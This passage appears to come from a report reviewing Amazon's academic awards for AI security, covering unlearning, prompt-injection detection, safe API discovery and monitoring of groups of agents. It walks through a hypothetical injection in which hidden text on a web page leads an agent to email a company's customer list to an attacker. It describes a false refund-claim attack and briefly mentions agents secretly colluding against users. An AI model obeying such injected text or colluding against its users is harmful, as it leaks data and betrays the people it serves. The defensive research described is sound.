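- **Heng Yin**, University of California, Riverside (spring 2022): AI for comparing compiled programs. As with Li's first award, the subject fits only this call among the five in that cycle.
- **Murat Kocaoglu**, Purdue University (fall 2023): causal anomaly detection in cloud data that change over time.
- **Hui Liu**, Michigan State University, and **Xiaorui Liu**, North Carolina State University (fall 2023): learning from graphs with approximate labels.
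- **Chongjie Zhang**, Washington University in St. Louis (spring 2024): reinforcement learning from stored data and stated preferences, without live trial and error.
- **Shiqing Ma**, University of Massachusetts Amherst (fall 2024): language models for attack detection, and ways to adapt detectors to new settings.
- **Peng Gao**, Virginia Tech (fall 2025): CortexCTI, an engine that would use threat intelligence to detect and respond to attacks in the cloud.

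## Projects that secure AI systems themselves

Six of the 22 projects Amazon has funded under the call since fall 2023 are about the security or reliability of AI systems, judging by their titles.

| Cycle | Projects | On AI systems | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2023 | 4 | 0 | None |
| Spring 2024 | 5 | 1 | Sijia Liu |
| Fall 2024 | 4 | 1 | Bernd Bischl |
| Spring 2025 | 5 | 2 | Yu Meng; Jelena Mirkovic and Alexey Tregubov |
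| Fall 2025 | 4 | 2 | Guofei Gu; Xiyang Hu and Yue Zhao |

The share of projects that secure AI systems rose from two of nine in 2024 to four of nine in 2025, which fits the growing number of AI security topics in the call. But the numbers are small, and deciding which projects count is a matter of judgement. Bischl's and Meng's projects aim to make models more reliable and do not involve an attacker. If they were not counted, the count would be four of 22.

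### Removing data from a trained model

Sijia Liu of Michigan State University received a spring 2024 award for "Fostering Trustworthy Generative AI: The Role of Machine Unlearning". Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen data from a model already trained on it. Amazon Science lists the project's title but no results.

Suppose a company trains a model on its support emails and later finds a customer's four-digit PIN in one of them. Deleting the email doesn't help, because the model may have memorised the PIN and could repeat it to a stranger. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without that email, which is very expensive for a large model.

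Most methods therefore adjust the existing model. A simple one trains it to do worse on the data it should forget while still doing well on everything else, by minimising:

L(keep) − λ × L(forget)

Here L is the model's average prediction error on each set of data, and λ is the weight given to forgetting. If λ is too small, the PIN stays in the model, but if it is too large, the training damages the model's other abilities.

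Researchers measure success by checking whether the model still performs well on other tasks and whether it behaves like one that was never trained on the data. A model never trained on the PIN would give it about a one in 10,000 chance, the same as any other code. Pushing that probability too low can also reveal the PIN. If the adjusted model gives it a one in a billion chance, an attacker who tests all 10,000 codes can pick out the one with the unusually low probability.

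The removal often doesn't last. Researchers have recovered supposedly removed material by training a model a little further, sometimes on text only loosely related to it. This suggests that many methods hide knowledge without erasing it. Hiding might be enough for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, where outsiders can't retrain it, but it is much less useful for a model that anyone can download.

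### How a prompt injection leads to an unwanted action

An AI agent can also leak secrets that were never in its training data, because it can open files and send messages. The call's three projects on agents would intervene at different points in an attack that causes such a leak. In a hypothetical example, an employee asks an agent to compare three suppliers' prices and email the result to a manager.

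1. The agent looks for suitable tools and finds a web browser, a file search and an email service. Mirkovic and Tregubov's project is about making this step safe.
2. The agent opens a supplier's web page. An attacker has added text in white letters on a white background, telling any AI that reads it to email the company's customer list to an outside address.
3. The model receives the page's text along with the employee's request. It has no reliable way to tell which text it should obey. A detector like the one Gu's group has built would look for the attacker's instruction here, before the model acts.
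4. The model follows the instruction and uses the file search to open the customer list. Hu and Zhao's system might notice that a price comparison doesn't require this file, and pause the agent.
5. The agent emails the list to the attacker. The company's mail server accepts the message because the agent has permission to send email.

Liu's work on unlearning would not help, since the customer list was in a file and not in the model.

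### Detecting the injected instruction

Guofei Gu of Texas A&M University received a fall 2025 award for "New Benchmark and Defense on Prompt Injection in Agentic AI Systems", according to Amazon Science. Gu's group had already published a benchmark and a defence in August 2025, before the call closed, so the award can't have funded them. They are still a good guide to what the new project might involve.

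*PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) presents a detector of the same name, based on the idea that attackers can reword an instruction endlessly but still need the model to perform an unauthorised task. The detector uses a language model to summarise each task in two to five words, then checks whether each task in the incoming text relates to the job that the system's owner set. For an email assistant, "reply to email" is related, but "send API token" (a kind of password for software) is not. The detector reports an attack if it finds even one unrelated task.

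The benchmark has three levels. The easy level uses known attacks on a single task, the medium level adds new techniques such as emotional appeals, and the hard level mixes several tasks in one prompt. PromptArmor, the most consistent of eight existing defences, missed about 4% of attacks on the easy level, 12% on the medium level and 35% on the hard level. DataSentinel made no mistakes on the easy level, but on the hard level it flagged every harmless prompt and missed 28% of attacks.

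The paper reports an overall miss rate of 67% for DataSentinel on the benchmark, which is higher than its miss rate on any of the three levels. That is impossible if both sets of results come from the same prompts.

PromptSleuth did much better than the existing defences. Running on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, it misclassified fewer than 0.1% of both harmless and malicious prompts in the group's own benchmark. AgentDojo, an older benchmark for agents that use tools, is a more informative test because other researchers designed it. On AgentDojo, PromptSleuth missed 3.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 11.7% and 3.6% for PromptArmor.

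If one prompt in 10,000 contained an attack, a false-positive rate of 2.4% would still mean about 250 false alarms for each attack caught. PromptSleuth is also slow. A simple request to GPT-5-mini took 5.6 seconds without the detector, and the average with it was 13.6 seconds. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini added only a quarter of a second, but it wrongly flagged 14% of harmless prompts in the group's benchmark, often because a document to be summarised contained something that looked like a task.

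Short summaries can also hide an attack. The employee in the example asked for an email, so a detector that reduced both the request and the injected instruction to "send email" would miss the attack. Wang and colleagues report a similar weakness, in which the model treats "write an email" and "send an email" as the same task.

Some attacks give an agent false information rather than a new task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that settles disputes for an online marketplace. The user tells it to base a refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence puts the refund at $1,074.99, perhaps by citing a false policy that adds a $175 repair cost. If the agent accepts this, it still performs the task it was given, but pays the wrong amount.

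The Amazon researchers built 90 cases of this kind and tested seven defences with five language models. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time. A defence that limits which tools the agent may use, and how, only reduced this to 15.4%, because the agent needs the refund tool anyway.

Another defence finds and removes suspicious text. It cut the success rate to 2.4% for attacks that directly stated the attacker's goal, such as "Issue a refund of $1,074.99". Attacks that made a false claim, such as one about what refund the platform had authorised, still succeeded 12.1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues did not test PromptSleuth, but it would probably miss many of these attacks, since paying a refund is clearly related to settling a refund dispute.

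The five models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind today's best. However, *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, found that greater capability does not by itself make a model robust to injections. Models rarely refused the injected instructions openly. Strengthening the model's own instructions was the most effective single defence, although its effect on ordinary work varied between models.

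Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that many defences look effective on existing benchmarks but fail in realistic agent settings. The benchmark in Gu's new project could therefore be more useful than the defence, particularly if it includes attacks like the false refund claim.

### Finding safe tools and monitoring groups of agents

Jelena Mirkovic and Alexey Tregubov of the University of Southern California won a joint award in spring 2025 for "Safe and Secure API Discovery for Agentic AI". An API lets one program use another, such as a payment service. Amazon Science does not describe the project's methods or results.

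A developer can give an agent a fixed list of APIs, which is fairly safe but limits the agent to tasks the developer foresaw. An agent that searches for APIs itself is more flexible, but it has to rely on descriptions written by strangers. An attacker could publish a fake currency converter that records whatever the agent sends it, or inject an instruction into the description of a real one.

A safe discovery system might check who published an API, test what it does, and limit the data that the agent may send to it. None of these measures would have stopped the attack on the price comparison, because all three tools were genuine and the malicious text was on a web page. The system could still have reduced the damage by withholding the file search tool, which the task didn't need.

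Xiyang Hu of Arizona State University and Yue Zhao of the University of Southern California share a fall 2025 award for "Securing Agentic AI: From Local Detection to Global Assurance". Hu outlined the plan in *Amazon honors ASU researcher for agentic AI security work*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business. Small monitors would check each agent's reasoning and tool use for abnormal behaviour. A "Global Interaction Graph" would record how agents interact over time. If the system detected a hidden chain of risky actions, it would automatically reduce the agents' privileges or pause their work.

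The graph is useful when no single action looks suspicious. For example, one agent might read customer records to prepare a sales report, a second might shorten the report, and a third might email it to a supplier. Each agent is doing its usual job, so a monitor watching only one of them might raise no alarm. The graph would show customer data moving from a private file to an outside address.

This is similar to a provenance graph, with agents in place of programs, and it fits Zhao's earlier award for anomaly detection in graphs. The new system will probably have the same problem with false alarms, and each one could do more harm because the system acts automatically. An analyst can ignore a false alert, but an agent paused by mistake stays paused until somebody restarts it.

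The word "assurance" in the title is ambitious, because a monitor can make attacks harder but can't guarantee that a group of agents is safe unless the researchers can also prove something about the attacks it might miss. The W. P. Carey School of Business reports no results yet. It says Hu is also studying how the structure of communication between agents can leak their memory, and whether agents' "skills" have more permissions than they need.

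Hu had been a research intern at Amazon during a PhD, and said that the challenges in Amazon's calls "align exactly with our mission". Spencer King also interned at Amazon before the ContextADBench award, so at least two projects involved someone on the academic side who had already worked there. Two cases are too few to show that this experience improves an applicant's chances.

### Projects with a looser link to security

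Bernd Bischl of Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich received a fall 2024 award for "Improving Generative and Foundation Models Reliability via Uncertainty-awareness". The project presumably aims to help models recognise when they might be wrong. If a model reports 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, about 90 should be right. An AI system that sorts security alerts could then handle the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a person. This would help less against a deliberate attack, because an attacker can look for inputs that make the model confidently wrong. Amazon Science gives no findings from the project.

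Yu Meng of the University of Virginia received a spring 2025 award for "Weakly-Supervised RLHF: Modeling Ambiguity and Uncertainty in Human Preferences". RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, commonly starts by asking people which of two answers they prefer. A separate model learns to give each answer a score, r, so that:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

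Datasets often record just one person's choice for each pair of answers, and Meng's project appears to address the information this loses. If six people in ten prefer answer A to answer B, A's score should be only about 0.4 higher than B's. If nine in ten prefer it, the gap should be about 2.2. But training on one person's choice alone pushes the gap as wide as possible, even if the next person would have disagreed.

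This work relates to security because unclear preferences are a kind of unreliable label, a problem the call has listed since 2020. Better preference data could also help developers train models to refuse harmful requests, a task where people often disagree about borderline cases. But the title doesn't mention attacks or security.

Christopher Fletcher and Sanjit Seshia of the University of California, Berkeley, share a spring 2025 award for designing and verifying key management services for "stateful confidential computing", a topic that fits neither half of the call. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a processor, so that even the cloud company operating the machine can't read the data. A key management service holds the encryption keys and should release them only to the right program. "Stateful" means that the program keeps information between runs, so an attacker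 might restore an old copy of that information, for example one from before an administrator removed a user's access.

The project's title doesn't mention AI. It probably falls under this call because the spring 2025 cycle did not include Amazon's calls on cryptography or automated reasoning, which left AI for Information Security as the closest fit.

### AI security under other Amazon calls

Amazon also funds academic work on AI security through other calls. These are some of the clearest examples from the lists for fall 2023, spring 2025 and fall 2025:

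| Cycle | Call | Recipients | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2023 | AWS AI | Eric Wong, University of Pennsylvania | Adversarial Manipulation of Prompting Interfaces |
| Spring 2025 | Agentic AI | Vitaly Shmatikov, Cornell University | Contextual Security for Multi-Agent Systems |
| Spring 2025 | Agentic AI | Maarten Sap, Carnegie Mellon University | OpenAgentSafety |
| Fall 2025 | Agentic AI | Lu Wang, University of Michigan | Benchmarking and Monitoring Multi-Agent Scheming |
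| Fall 2025 | Agentic AI | Muhao Chen, University of California, Davis, and Zhengzhong Tu, Texas A&M University | FlowGuard |
| Fall 2025 | AWS Cryptography | Yevgeniy Dodis, New York University | Machine Unlearning and Computational Assumptions for AI |
| Fall 2025 | AWS Cryptography | Yael Kalai, Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Enhancing AI Safety Using Cryptography |

Several of these overlap with the AI for Information Security projects. Shmatikov's project, like Hu and Zhao's, concerns the security of systems with several agents, and Dodis's is on the same subject as Liu's. FlowGuard tests web agents by attacking them. Lu Wang's project addresses a different threat, in which agents secretly work together against their users' wishes. A filter for malicious web pages wouldn't stop that, because there might be no outside attacker.

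The AI for Information Security lists therefore understate Amazon's academic funding for AI security. In fall 2025 they include two projects on the subject, while the table has four from other calls in the same cycle. Researchers who study agent security can often choose between calls, and in fall 2025 they had a financial reason to choose another, because AI for Information Security offered the fewest computing credits.
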